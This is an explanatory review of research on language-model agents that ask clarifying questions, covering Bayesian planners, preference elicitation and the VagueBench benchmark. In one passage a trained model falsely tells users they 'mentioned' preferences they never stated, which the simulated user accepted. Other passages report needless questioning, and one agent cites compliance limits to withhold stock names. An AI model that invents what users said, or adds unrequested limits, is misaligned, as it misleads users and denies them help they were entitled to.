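Choudhury and colleagues also paired GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-72B, each taking a turn in each role, to remove the advantage an agent has when the same model asks and answers the questions. BED-LLM kept its lead in Twenty Questions, and in the film test its advantage was clearest in these mixed pairs. This is encouraging for use with people, because no model predicts their replies perfectly. But no people took part in the tests, and the ratings came from a language model reading a summary, not from the MovieLens users.

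### Later tests and the cost of each question

BED-LLM took 5.6 times as long as direct prompting in the original experiments. Other researchers have since measured a much larger slowdown and smaller benefits.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) reimplemented BED-LLM with the same main settings and the same 100 animals. With Qwen2.5-14B, it did substantially worse than direct prompting on animals but better on plants, and was 25 to 36 times slower. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) tried BED-LLM with a small version of Google's Gemma 4. It did only modestly better than the same model reasoning by itself, did worse in some categories than the model without reasoning, and took about 40 minutes per game.

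Both groups were promoting a rival method, but their results give reason for caution about using BED-LLM with small models. Kriz and colleagues suggest that BED-LLM is limited by how well the model can estimate the probabilities it needs. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because in the original study Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 8% to 63% on animals. Implementation details probably matter too.

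Rival methods calculate expected information gain during training and reward a model for questions that score high, so that it later asks good questions without the calculation. The model that Kriz and colleagues trained needed 39 seconds per game and solved more games than BED-LLM in most categories. It's less clear how well such training transfers to new tasks. Their model did well on categories it had not seen, but *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trains models to imitate a Bayesian agent, found no transfer to tasks left out of the training. Planners like BED-LLM are slow, but they need no training for a new task.

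### CA-BED, which looks further ahead

BED-LLM scores a question only by the reply it will get. CA-BED, a planner by Arnould and colleagues, simulates two exchanges. It proposes three questions, works out the belief state after each possible reply, and proposes follow-ups for each of those states. A question's value is the average reduction in entropy across its possible replies, assuming the agent asks the best follow-up after each one.

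CA-BED also keeps a separate probability for each hypothesis instead of weighting the survivors equally. The language model writes the likelihoods out as numbers, since many models don't expose their word probabilities or give extreme ones. CA-BED softens each likelihood by multiplying it by 0.7 and adding 0.3, the same formula that let a contradicted item keep 30% of its weight in the softened version of UoT described earlier. It stops at the same 80% confidence. With five equally likely suspects, it needs at least three replies to reach that level, even if every reply fits the culprit perfectly and contradicts the other four.

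Arnould and colleagues tested CA-BED on the 111-item version of Twenty Questions and on Detective Cases, a set of 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each. DeepSeek-V3.2 both asked and answered the questions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Detective Cases | Twenty Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 27.6 | 57.7 |
| UoT | 29.0 | 60.4 |
| UoT with softened elimination | 33.0 | 90.1 |
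| CA-BED | 46.0 | 82.9 |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 38.0 | 89.2 |

CA-BED beat direct prompting by an average of 21.8 points but used 1.8 more turns. In Twenty Questions, most of the benefit seems to come from no longer eliminating hypotheses outright, because UoT did at least as well as CA-BED once it was given the same change. But with two other models asking the questions, CA-BED beat the modified UoT by 4 and 7 points. Multiple-choice questions cut the average game from 12.8 turns to 8.8 but lowered performance in the murder mysteries, where the model often wrote overlapping options.

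We don't know how much the look-ahead contributes, because Arnould and colleagues tested neither BED-LLM nor a version of CA-BED with a shorter tree. Kriz and colleagues offer some evidence from their trained models. Rewarding a model for information gained over two steps helped a lot in an artificial diagnosis task where the agent first had to ask for context that was useless by itself. The benefit was small in Twenty Questions, where most games offer a good question at every point, so the agent gains little by asking a less informative one first.

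A test by Arnould and colleagues complicates the case for CA-BED. They gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model and asked it for the answer. In Detective Cases, it solved 94.9% of the conversations from direct prompting but only 43.0% of those from CA-BED. They point out that an agent without a planner often guesses outright, and a confirmed guess makes the answer easy to find in the transcript. That doesn't explain why the directly prompted agent itself named the culprit in only 27.6% of cases. It may have asked good enough questions but failed to use the replies, in which case CA-BED's advantage lies more in keeping track of replies than in choosing questions.

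### InfoGatherer, which separates ignorance from doubt

BED-LLM and CA-BED must divide belief among individual hypotheses even when no evidence supports the division. An agent with no evidence about three diseases assigns each a probability of one third, and so does an agent with good evidence that all three are equally common. *InfoGatherer* distinguishes these cases using Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an agent assign belief to a set of hypotheses without dividing it among the members.

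Suppose a patient with a sore throat and a cough has an allergy, flu or COVID, and a medical text lists flu and COVID as possible causes of these symptoms. The agent might put a mass of 0.7 on the set {flu, COVID} and the remaining 0.3 on the set of all three, to represent the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. To make a decision, it divides each mass equally among the members of its set, so flu and COVID get 45% each and allergy gets 10%.

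InfoGatherer measures the uncertainty in these masses with two terms, which together make up a quantity called Deng entropy:

$$E(m) = \sum_A m(A) \log_2\left(2^{|A|} - 1\right) - \sum_A m(A) \log_2 m(A)$$

Here *m(A)* is the mass on set *A*, and *|A|* is the number of hypotheses in it. The first term, nonspecificity, is high when belief is assigned to large sets. The second, discord, is high when belief is spread over competing sets. In the example, nonspecificity is 1.95 and discord is 0.88. If later evidence assigned a mass of 0.5 to flu alone and 0.5 to COVID alone, nonspecificity would fall to zero and discord would be 1. InfoGatherer first asks the questions expected to reduce nonspecificity most, then targets discord once little nonspecificity remains.

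The masses come from medical textbooks or legal sources. A language model reads these and builds a network that links the hypotheses to symptoms or facts the user could report. When two passages contradict each other, InfoGatherer moves the conflicting mass to the full set, so that the conflict counts as ignorance. It answers once a hypothesis reaches 85%, and gives no answer if none has after 15 turns.

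The tests used 1,273 medical exam questions and 211 bar exam questions. The opening request left out details that a simulated client held. The table gives success rates in percent, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Method | Law, GPT-5 nano | Law, Qwen3 32B | Medicine, GPT-5 nano | Medicine, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UoT | 32.8 (4.9) | 60.8 (5.1) | 63.8 (7.6) | 59.5 (8.3) |
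| InfoGatherer with ordinary probabilities | 61.3 (6.2) | 57.9 (5.7) | 67.5 (8.3) | 64.2 (8.0) |
| InfoGatherer | 66.5 (5.9) | 64.3 (5.4) | 69.3 (7.4) | 68.1 (7.1) |

The comparison with UoT is weak evidence about Dempster-Shafer theory, because UoT had no documents and its legal score nearly doubled with a change of model. The version with ordinary probabilities is a fairer comparison, since it used the same documents and also chose questions by expected information gain. Belief masses added 1.8 to 6.4 points over that version and saved up to one turn. The gains are modest, and 5.2 points in law amounts to 11 cases, but belief masses scored higher in all four comparisons.

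The documents had mixed effects. With GPT-5 nano, replacing the legal sources with a reference text written by the model lowered the success rate slightly, from 66.5% to 64.1%, and lengthened conversations from 5.9 to 8.2 turns. In medicine, the model's own text led to a higher success rate than the textbooks, 74.6% compared with 69.3%.

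## PEP, which predicts a new user's preferences from a few answers

PEP learns from data about other users, and can then use a new user's answers to predict preferences it has not asked about. BED-LLM relied instead on a language model's guesses about what kinds of film fan exist. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) now calls the method CAPE, but an earlier version of the paper called it PEP. "Cold start" means the agent has no history with the user.

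A pregnant woman and a marathon runner might each ask an assistant how to treat a headache without saying what kind of answer they want. The woman might want reassurance and plain language, while the runner might want clinical detail. Each way that answers can differ, such as how much clinical detail they give, is a preference *dimension*. In Bose and colleagues' tests, a task has 20 to 30 dimensions, a user cares about two to four of them, and the agent can ask up to five questions. If an agent asked about five of 25 dimensions at random and the user cared about three, it would miss all three about half the time.

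### Why asking can make an answer worse

PEP's test users come from an earlier benchmark, *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to invent 100 people and decide how each would want various problems explained. One is a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi, whose 23 preferences about a school maths problem include visual aids, a patient tone and analogies with gardening. The figure of two to four preferences per user counts only those left after Bose and colleagues removed the most common and the rarest dimensions.

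Li and colleagues compared three responses to each problem: a generic one, one written after the model could ask up to five questions, and one written with the user's full profile. They tested 21 models on ten sets of problems. In 61 of the 210 combinations, or 29%, the responses written after questioning suited users less well on average than the generic ones. Bose and colleagues describe this as 29% of attempts, but each combination covers 1,000 conversations, so the share of individual conversations in which questioning led to a worse response could be higher or lower.

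The models asked only 1.4 to 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to produce better-suited responses. Li and colleagues suggest that the models overcorrected, changing parts of the response that were already fine. When Li and colleagues made models ask two, four or eight questions, asking more improved responses to social problems but worsened those in maths and science.

Personalising the responses also made them less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of problems when they answered generically, 61.8% when they had the user's full profile and 60.1% when they had to ask about the user's preferences. Most of the loss therefore came from following the preferences, and better questions would not fix that part. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and newer ones may do better.

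### From one answer to a whole profile

PEP works in two stages. In the first, before it meets the user, it studies complete profiles of other people and learns how their preferences go together. It summarises what kind of person someone is in a hidden variable *z*, which might be one of several user types. In the second stage, it keeps a belief state over *z* for the new user and updates it after every answer:

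$$P(z \mid h_t) \propto P(v_t \mid c_t, z)\; P(z \mid h_{t-1})$$

Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is the dimension the agent asks about in turn *t*, *v<sub>t</sub>* is the user's answer, and *h<sub>t</sub>* is everything the agent has heard so far. The answer raises the probability of the kinds of user who often give it. The new probabilities for *z* then change the forecast for every other dimension.

PEP can choose its next question by picking the remaining dimension with the highest expected information gain. BED-LLM chooses among its candidate questions in the same way, but PEP's hypotheses are the possible values of *z*.

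Suppose there are two equally common types of user. A type A user wants reassurance with probability 0.9 and clinical detail with probability 0.2. For type B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The agent asks about reassurance and the user says yes. The probability that a user is type A and says yes is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for type B it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability that this user is type A rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. The probability that the user wants clinical detail becomes 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.8, or about 0.31, although the agent never asked about it.

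| Probability that the user | Before asking | After a yes to reassurance | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| is type A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| wants clinical detail | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Asking about reassurance would provide an average of 0.40 bits of information about the user's type, compared with 0.28 bits for clinical detail, so PEP would ask about reassurance first. Bose and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which asks about the dimension whose answer is hardest to predict. That rule would start with clinical detail, because the chance of a yes is exactly 50%, compared with 55% for reassurance.

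The main experiments used a version without types. For each dimension, PEP learns a linear formula that predicts the user's preference, on a scale from 1 to 5, from the other preferences the user has revealed. Using an information-gain rule, it then favours the question expected to most reduce uncertainty in the remaining predictions. Each formula has about 29 parameters, and the four test sets have about 400 dimensions in total, so the whole model has roughly 12,000 parameters. After five questions, PEP passes the predicted profile to a separate language model, GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

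### The comparison with reinforcement learning

PEP's main rival is Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Bose and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions. The model questions a simulated user. GPT-4.1 then writes a response based on what the model found out, and the model receives one score for how well the response suits that user. The training method, GRPO, runs each conversation several times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average.

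Bose and colleagues took 100 problems from each of four PrefDisco sets, with 50 users per problem, and kept a fifth of the problems for testing. In the table, a generic response scores 0 and a response written with the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
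| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| **PEP** | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

PEP beat reinforcement learning by about 12 points. An agent that asks nothing and treats every user as average also beat reinforcement learning, by 7 points overall and on three of the four sets. PEP's five questions therefore account for about 5 points of its lead.

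The same head start affects the comparison of how many questions each method needs. To match PEP's scores, the trained model needed 2.5 times as many questions in maths and 7 times as many in medicine. On social reasoning and common sense, the trained model scored lower after 15 questions than PEP did after one. But the population average already beats the trained model on those two sets, so the gap there mostly reflects what PEP knows about people in general. The paper's earlier version reported that PEP needed three to five times fewer questions.

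The prompted model's low score is hard to interpret because it's unclear how much the model was allowed to guess. One version of its instructions asks for a complete profile, while another tells it to include only preferences that the user has given evidence for. An agent that follows the second version cannot fill in the rest of the profile, which is what PEP does best.

### Asking everyone the same questions

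Bose and colleagues also measured how often the next question changes when two users give different answers to the same question. PEP's next question changed 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 0% to 28% for the trained model. In maths, the trained model asked everyone the same five questions.

In one medical problem, the trained model began with the same three questions for eight users with different preferences. It asked about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, but only one user, an inspector, had any of these among their preferences. Another user, a violin maker, wanted the symptoms grouped into patterns and a pace he could control. The model asked him about neither, and he answered four of its five questions by saying he had no strong preference.

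Two variants of the training failed in other ways. Without a list of dimensions, the model always opened by asking how the user would like the information presented. When Bose and colleagues gave the model the list and a more talkative simulated user, it began its questions with "You mentioned" and named a preference the user had never stated. The simulated user accepted these claims, so the training did not discourage them.

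Bose and colleagues blame the single score at the end, which does not indicate which questions were useful. The model then settles on a fixed list of questions that does acceptably on average. In maths, though, that list produced the trained model's best result and the only one above the population average. A fixed list can work well if many users care about the same things.

Changing the questions also doesn't guarantee a better response. CollabLLM, a model trained for conversation in general, changed its follow-ups in maths more often than PEP did (44% of the time against 39%) but scored only 26.4. The measure also counts changes unrelated to the user's answer. In maths, and in social reasoning, where PEP's rate was 62%, Bose and colleagues used a partly random selection rule, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

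### How much of the gain comes from planning

Ablations test a method by removing one part at a time. The most informative one removes what PEP has learned about how preferences go together. Without it, PEP stays close to the population average however many questions it asks. Choosing the questions at random does much less harm. After five questions, PEP had closed 24% of the gap to a response based on the full profile, compared with 21% for the random version, which caught up after one more question.

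Another test compared asking random questions with choosing them by one of four scoring rules, including expected information gain. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, random questions scored within 0.01 of the best rule on every test set, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. PEP therefore gains mainly from what it infers from the answers and very little from planning which questions to ask.

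The comparison with reinforcement learning can't show the value of planning either, because the two methods learned from different feedback. Both had access to the same complete profiles, as Bose and colleagues point out, but PEP's training data give the user's preference on each dimension separately, whereas the reinforcement learning model gets a single reward after five questions. With 20 dimensions, there are 1.86 million possible sequences of five questions. Bose and colleagues argue that the amount of data needed for reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of questions allowed, while the amount PEP needs doesn't depend on that number. This argument is about supervision, and they describe the comparison as between "two supervision structures, not two acquisition rules".

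They also describe a fairer comparison, which they have not tested. It would keep PEP's belief model and use reinforcement learning only to choose the questions, with a reward for every turn. A simpler check would be to fill the gaps in the trained model's profiles with population averages. If that removed most of the 12-point difference, the trained model's main weakness would be poor guesses about preferences it had not asked about.

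*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) provides better evidence that a belief state helps by itself, because it compared two methods that both lacked data about other people. The study used choices that people had made in seven surveys, including which cars they would buy and how they travelled around London. A language model first estimated each person's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to save an hour of travel. One method turned these estimates into probabilities and updated them by Bayes' rule after each choice. The other gave the same language model the same choices in its prompt and asked it to predict the next one.

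The explicit method was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than the prompted model and never significantly worse. On four of the seven datasets, the prompted model fell further behind as it saw more choices. The language model was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, so a reasoning model might narrow the gap. The choices the methods saw came from survey designers or people's own trips, so the study tests belief updating separately from question selection.

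### Users unlike the training population

PEP was trained and tested only on users invented by language models, and the same models wrote both sets. These users' preferences may be more neatly correlated than real people's. Three graduate students checked which dimensions the models had marked as relevant in 20 scenarios, and Li and colleagues report 61.5% agreement with the students' majority vote. In an appendix, they describe this figure as the students' average agreement with their own majority, but that average cannot be below two thirds when three people answer yes or no. The figure is probably the language models' agreement with the students, for which guessing would score 50%.

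PEP can serve an unusual user poorly, as the two-type example shows. Suppose the pregnant woman is a doctor who wants both reassurance and clinical detail, as 17% of users in that example do. Once she says yes to reassurance, PEP lowers its forecast for clinical detail to 31%. If it doesn't ask about clinical detail, she will probably get a response without it. If it does ask, her second yes lowers the probability that she is type A from 82% back to 53%. PEP then has both preferences right, but it can predict almost nothing about her others because neither type describes her well.

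Random questions may also do worse for such people than PEP's results suggest. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, tested a similar approach on real answers to political surveys and maths exercises, and on a guessing game. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict a person's answers from their other answers, and chose questions by expected information gain. Choosing questions this way beat asking random ones, with the largest advantage in predicting answers that fewer than 30% of people give. Looking several questions ahead helped further.

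Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an agent can trust its own simulations. Let *Z* be the answers it wants to predict, *p* its forecast after the best questions it could choose, and *q* the true probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(Z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p[\log p(Z)] - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[\log^2 p(Z)]\;\chi^2(q \,\|\, p)}$$

The left side is how well the agent predicts real people, and the first term on the right is how well it would predict them if its own probabilities were correct. The χ² term measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, and it becomes very large if people often give answers to which the agent assigns almost no probability. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, so a large mismatch removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the agent will do badly.

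PEP can't learn about a dimension that isn't on its list. If the pregnant woman's main concern is which painkillers are safe for the baby, her answers about tone or detail won't reveal it. The test problems were new, but PEP needs a formula for each dimension, so people in the training data must already have expressed preferences on the same dimensions. PEP had about 4,000 complete profiles for each test set. Such profiles would be hard to collect from real people, because none of the 25 participants in the sweater study could answer all ten questions outright.

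The surveys that Arcanjo and colleagues used suggest that real population data help most when little is known about the user. For London journeys, a model fitted to other travellers' choices predicted a new traveller's choice correctly 78% of the time before seeing any of that person's own choices. The language model's estimates were right 62% of the time, and a model with no information about preferences was right 22% of the time. The population model's lead shrank as more of the traveller's own choices became available.

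Where no population data exist, a language model can provide a starting point. Its estimates scored about as well as those from a survey of 6 to 40 people, on a measure that penalises misplaced confidence as well as error. A new service could start with the model's estimates and switch to population data after surveying a few dozen users, although PEP's much longer list of dimensions would probably require surveying more.

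## VagueBench and DialogGRPO, a test and a training method for asking

The planners described so far, from Uncertainty of Thoughts (UoT) to PEP, assume that some information is missing. A general assistant can't assume that, because some requests are already complete and asking about them would waste the user's time. VagueBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, tests both whether an agent asks when it should and what it asks. DialogGRPO is their method for training a language model to do both. The trained model is a black-box planner, but DialogGRPO scores its questions during training much as an explicit planner would.

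### From complete requests to vague ones

Zhang and colleagues began with more than 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant. They kept only the 4,930, or about 5%, that a competent assistant could answer well without asking anything. Nearly half of these are requests for advice or analysis, and another 31% are requests for information.

Language models then marked the words that make each request clear. One example is "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". It contains three information units: the goal (a summary), the format (five bullet points) and the focus (economics). From each complete request, a model wrote two vaguer ones:

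- The *intent-vague* version hides the goal but keeps the details: "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications".
- The *fully vague* version hides the goal and most of the details: "Help me work on this article".

The complete request is known, so everything the model removed from it can be listed. Intent-vague requests still contain 77% of the units on average, and fully vague requests contain 19%. A complete request has about six units, so the agent has roughly 1.4 units to recover when the request is intent-vague and 4.9 when it is fully vague. The test uses 250 complete requests, each in all three versions, and the other 4,680 are for training.

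The simulated user, played by the model GLM-5.1, holds the complete request. In one example, someone wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at around $120 per person and with a private room, but types only "Palo Alto Japanese food". If the agent asks roughly how much they want to spend, the simulated user answers $120. It reveals every hidden unit that a question matches and nothing else. If a question matches none, it deflects with a reply such as "you decide for me". The agent gets no credit for asking about the same unit twice.

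### Models answer first

The table shows how often seven untrained models asked a question instead of answering, in percent.

| Model | Intent-vague | Fully vague |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Model size makes little difference. GPT-oss-120B is 15 times as large as Qwen3-8B but still answers at least 96% of vague requests immediately. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the later stages of training, which mostly reward direct answers to single messages.

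Two features of the test make the models look worse. VagueBench counts a response as answering even when the model answers and then asks a question, such as whether the user has other preferences. Also, two human annotators judged that 96% to 100% of a sample of vague requests called for a question, but they could see the complete requests. Someone who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might reasonably have listed a few restaurants.

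Other researchers have found the same tendency to varying degrees. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, computer tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions. They ran each model in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context. The models asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on average in three harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. The harness can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

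The kind of information missing probably matters too, since some requests are impossible to answer without it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions that no longer included the thing being asked about, and the models asked for clarification 33.7% of the time.

### How DialogGRPO scores a question

The training method GRPO did worse than a population average in the PEP study, where each conversation received one score at the end. DialogGRPO instead compares questions the agent could ask at the same point in a conversation.

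Before training, Zhang and colleagues map out possible conversations for each request. Each state on this map is the set of units the agent has so far.

1. At each state, GLM-5.1 proposes several questions. It can see which units are still hidden, but the model in training can't.
2. The simulated user answers each question. If the answer contains new units, it leads to a new state. If not, the question stays on the map as a bad example.
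3. States with the same recovered units merge. Asking about format and then focus leads to the same state as asking in the opposite order, so the program has to explore what comes next only once.
4. A route ends when the agent has all the units, when a language model judges that it knows enough to answer, or when the route reaches a maximum length.

The map is a *directed acyclic graph*, a network of one-way links without loops, because the agent never loses a unit it has recovered.

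Each question then gets two rewards. The immediate reward depends on *n*, the number of new units it recovers, up to a cap:

$$R_{\text{imm}} = \alpha \min(n, \delta_{\max})$$

The look-ahead reward averages the results of *K* routes sampled from the state the question leads to:

$$Q = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (F_k - \lambda L_k)$$

Here *F<sub>k</sub>* is the coverage score at the end of route *k*, *L<sub>k</sub>* is the route's length in questions, and λ is the penalty for each question. The total reward is *R* = *Q* + *R*<sub>imm</sub>. A question that recovers nothing gets the average look-ahead reward at its state, minus λ.

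Finally, DialogGRPO compares the questions at each state. A question's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes every question in the group more likely, but with a weight of exp(*A*/β), so the better ones gain most.

Suppose a user writes "Help me work on this article". The paper doesn't give the reward constants, so this example assumes that α is 0.1, the cap is 2 and λ is 0.05. It also assumes that *L<sub>k</sub>* counts only the questions still to come.

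| Question | New units | Immediate | Look-ahead | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should I do with it, and in what format? | 2 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| What should I focus on? | 1 | 0.10 | 0.925 | 1.025 | 0.04 |
| Who wrote it? | 0 | none | none | 0.888 | −1.24 |

After the first question, only the focus is missing, so one more question gives full coverage and a score of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. After the second, the goal and format are missing. Asking about them together, in one sampled route, scores 0.95, and asking about them separately, in another, scores 0.90, for an average of 0.925. The third question's score is the average of 0.95 and 0.925, minus 0.05. If β is 1, the weights are 3.3, 1.0 and 0.3, so the first question counts more than eleven times as much as the third.

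Since the map is complete before training begins, no simulated user has to run while the model learns.

### Asking on the right requests

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B in this way and compared it with four other versions of the same model. "Fine-tuning" here means training the model to imitate the highest-scoring routes on the map, without comparing questions. The figures are the percentage of requests on which each version asked a question.

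| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Intent-vague | Fully vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| UoT | 58.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 |
| **DialogGRPO** | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

The prompted model asked more often on complete requests than on intent-vague ones. The prompt made it ask more without making it better at telling when something was missing. UoT asked only slightly more often on vague requests than on complete ones, whereas both trained versions can tell the two kinds of request apart.

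The prompt was weak, though, because it only told the model that it could ask a question when necessary, one at a time. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, compared several prompts for GPT-5.4. When told to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, the model asked 0.97 repeated questions per conversation, averaged over three datasets, up from nearly zero, and its irrelevant questions rose to 1.05 on a weighted count. The researchers then had an AI tool review 600 conversations and write more detailed instructions. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, these instructions raised the share of conversations without a wrong assumption or a bad question from 32% to 39%. A careful prompt can therefore reduce over-asking, but most conversations still contained a mistake.

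Zhang and colleagues say DialogGRPO learns not to ask needlessly because it compares questions with one another, which suppresses asking when every available question is poor. Their formulas don't support this, because if all the questions at a state are equally poor, each has an advantage of zero and a weight of 1, and the model still learns to ask them. Fine-tuning, which doesn't compare questions, already reduces asking on complete requests to 6.4%. The model more likely learns when not to ask from training examples in which the agent has enough information and answers.

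### How much the questions improve the answer

Coverage compares the final answer with the full list of units and penalises additions as well as omissions. The next table includes the best score among the seven untrained models.

| Version | Intent-vague | Fully vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, UoT | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
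| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B, DialogGRPO** | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Best untrained model | 0.60 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.54 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | not reported |

DialogGRPO beats the best untrained model by a substantial margin on fully vague requests, but by only 0.04 on intent-vague ones. A strong model can often guess the goal when the request already contains most of the details, and Claude scores 0.60 on intent-vague requests while answering more than nine in ten of them immediately. Many users would probably accept slightly lower coverage to avoid being questioned.

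Even the improvement over the untrained Qwen model isn't all due to questions. On complete requests, coverage rises by 0.16 although the trained model almost never asks, so it has evidently also learned to write answers that match the list better. Coverage rises by about the same amount, 0.15, on intent-vague requests, so the questions may add little there. On fully vague requests it rises by 0.29, of which perhaps 0.13 is due to the questions.

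A comparison on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. CollabLLM, an earlier trained model built on Llama, asked questions on only 3.2% of intent-vague requests, compared with 76.6% for DialogGRPO. Coverage on these requests was 0.59 for CollabLLM and 0.61 for DialogGRPO. The gap was wider on fully vague requests, where there is more to find out, with coverage of 0.37 for CollabLLM and 0.49 for DialogGRPO.

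DialogGRPO also recovers more units per questioning turn than fine-tuning does, with an information acquisition rate of 0.76 compared with 0.64 on intent-vague requests and 0.87 against 0.80 on fully vague ones. Gemini's rate on fully vague requests is also 0.80, but VagueBench calculates the rate only for conversations in which the model asks, and Gemini asked in nine, compared with 228 for DialogGRPO.

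Removing either reward makes the results worse. Without the look-ahead reward, coverage falls to 0.58 on intent-vague requests and 0.60 on fully vague ones, slightly below fine-tuning. The acquisition rate barely changes, so the model still collects units, but they help the final answer less. Without the immediate reward, the acquisition rate on intent-vague requests drops from 0.76 to 0.68 and coverage drops from 0.64 to 0.60, while results on fully vague requests change little.

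The effect of training models to ask questions carries over only partly to other tasks. On AmbigQA, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%, and a Gemma model trained the same way did so on 34.4%. On MultiWOZ, a set of tasks such as booking a hotel, Qwen's success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7%, still below GPT-5.4's 39.9%.

### A cooperative user and a well-informed question writer

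VagueBench's simulated user answers every relevant question clearly and never loses patience. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, and they regard their results as a likely upper bound. The simulated user is especially helpful when a question covers several units, because it always answers every part, and the immediate reward encourages the model to ask such questions. A real person who is asked for the city, the occasion and the budget in one sentence may well answer only the last.

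GLM-5.1 writes the questions for the training map and also simulates the user in both training and testing, so the trained model may have learned phrasings that GLM-5.1 recognises particularly well. A test with a different simulated user would show whether that matters, but the paper doesn't include one.

Another problem is that the question writer can see the hidden units. If GLM-5.1 is shown that this diner wants a private room, it can propose asking about private rooms, even though most people looking for Japanese food in Palo Alto may not care. Across thousands of requests, the trained model should learn which questions are usually worth asking, much as PEP learns from other users' profiles. But every training example was written with access to the answer, and the data contain few questions that seemed sensible and turned out to be useless.

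A model can also recover units without helping the user. In one of the paper's sample conversations, someone asks about short-term stocks for next Monday. The model asks whether they want recommendations or analysis, how much risk they accept and whether they are a private investor, and gets a useful-looking answer each time. It then gives much the same advice it could have given without asking, which is to follow the leading companies in popular sectors and set a stop-loss. It says that compliance limits prevent it from naming any stocks.

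### What other training methods reward

Earlier methods judged questions by the answers they led to. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) invented a set of users and had GPT-4 write an ideal answer for each pair of user and task. They simulated ten conversations per pair, kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and trained a small Mistral model on the kept conversations. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of cases. When the original model wrote the answers using the trained model's conversations, that figure never exceeded 57%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to use the replies, which fits the VagueBench results on complete requests. With two other simulated users, the win rate peaked at 65% and 62%.

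*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each response by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. It is the only one of these methods with a sizeable test on real people. In that test, 201 participants wrote a document with one of three assistants, and those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the untrained model. Participants complained that a version only prompted to ask questions kept repeating itself. But CollabLLM also asks unnecessary questions. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

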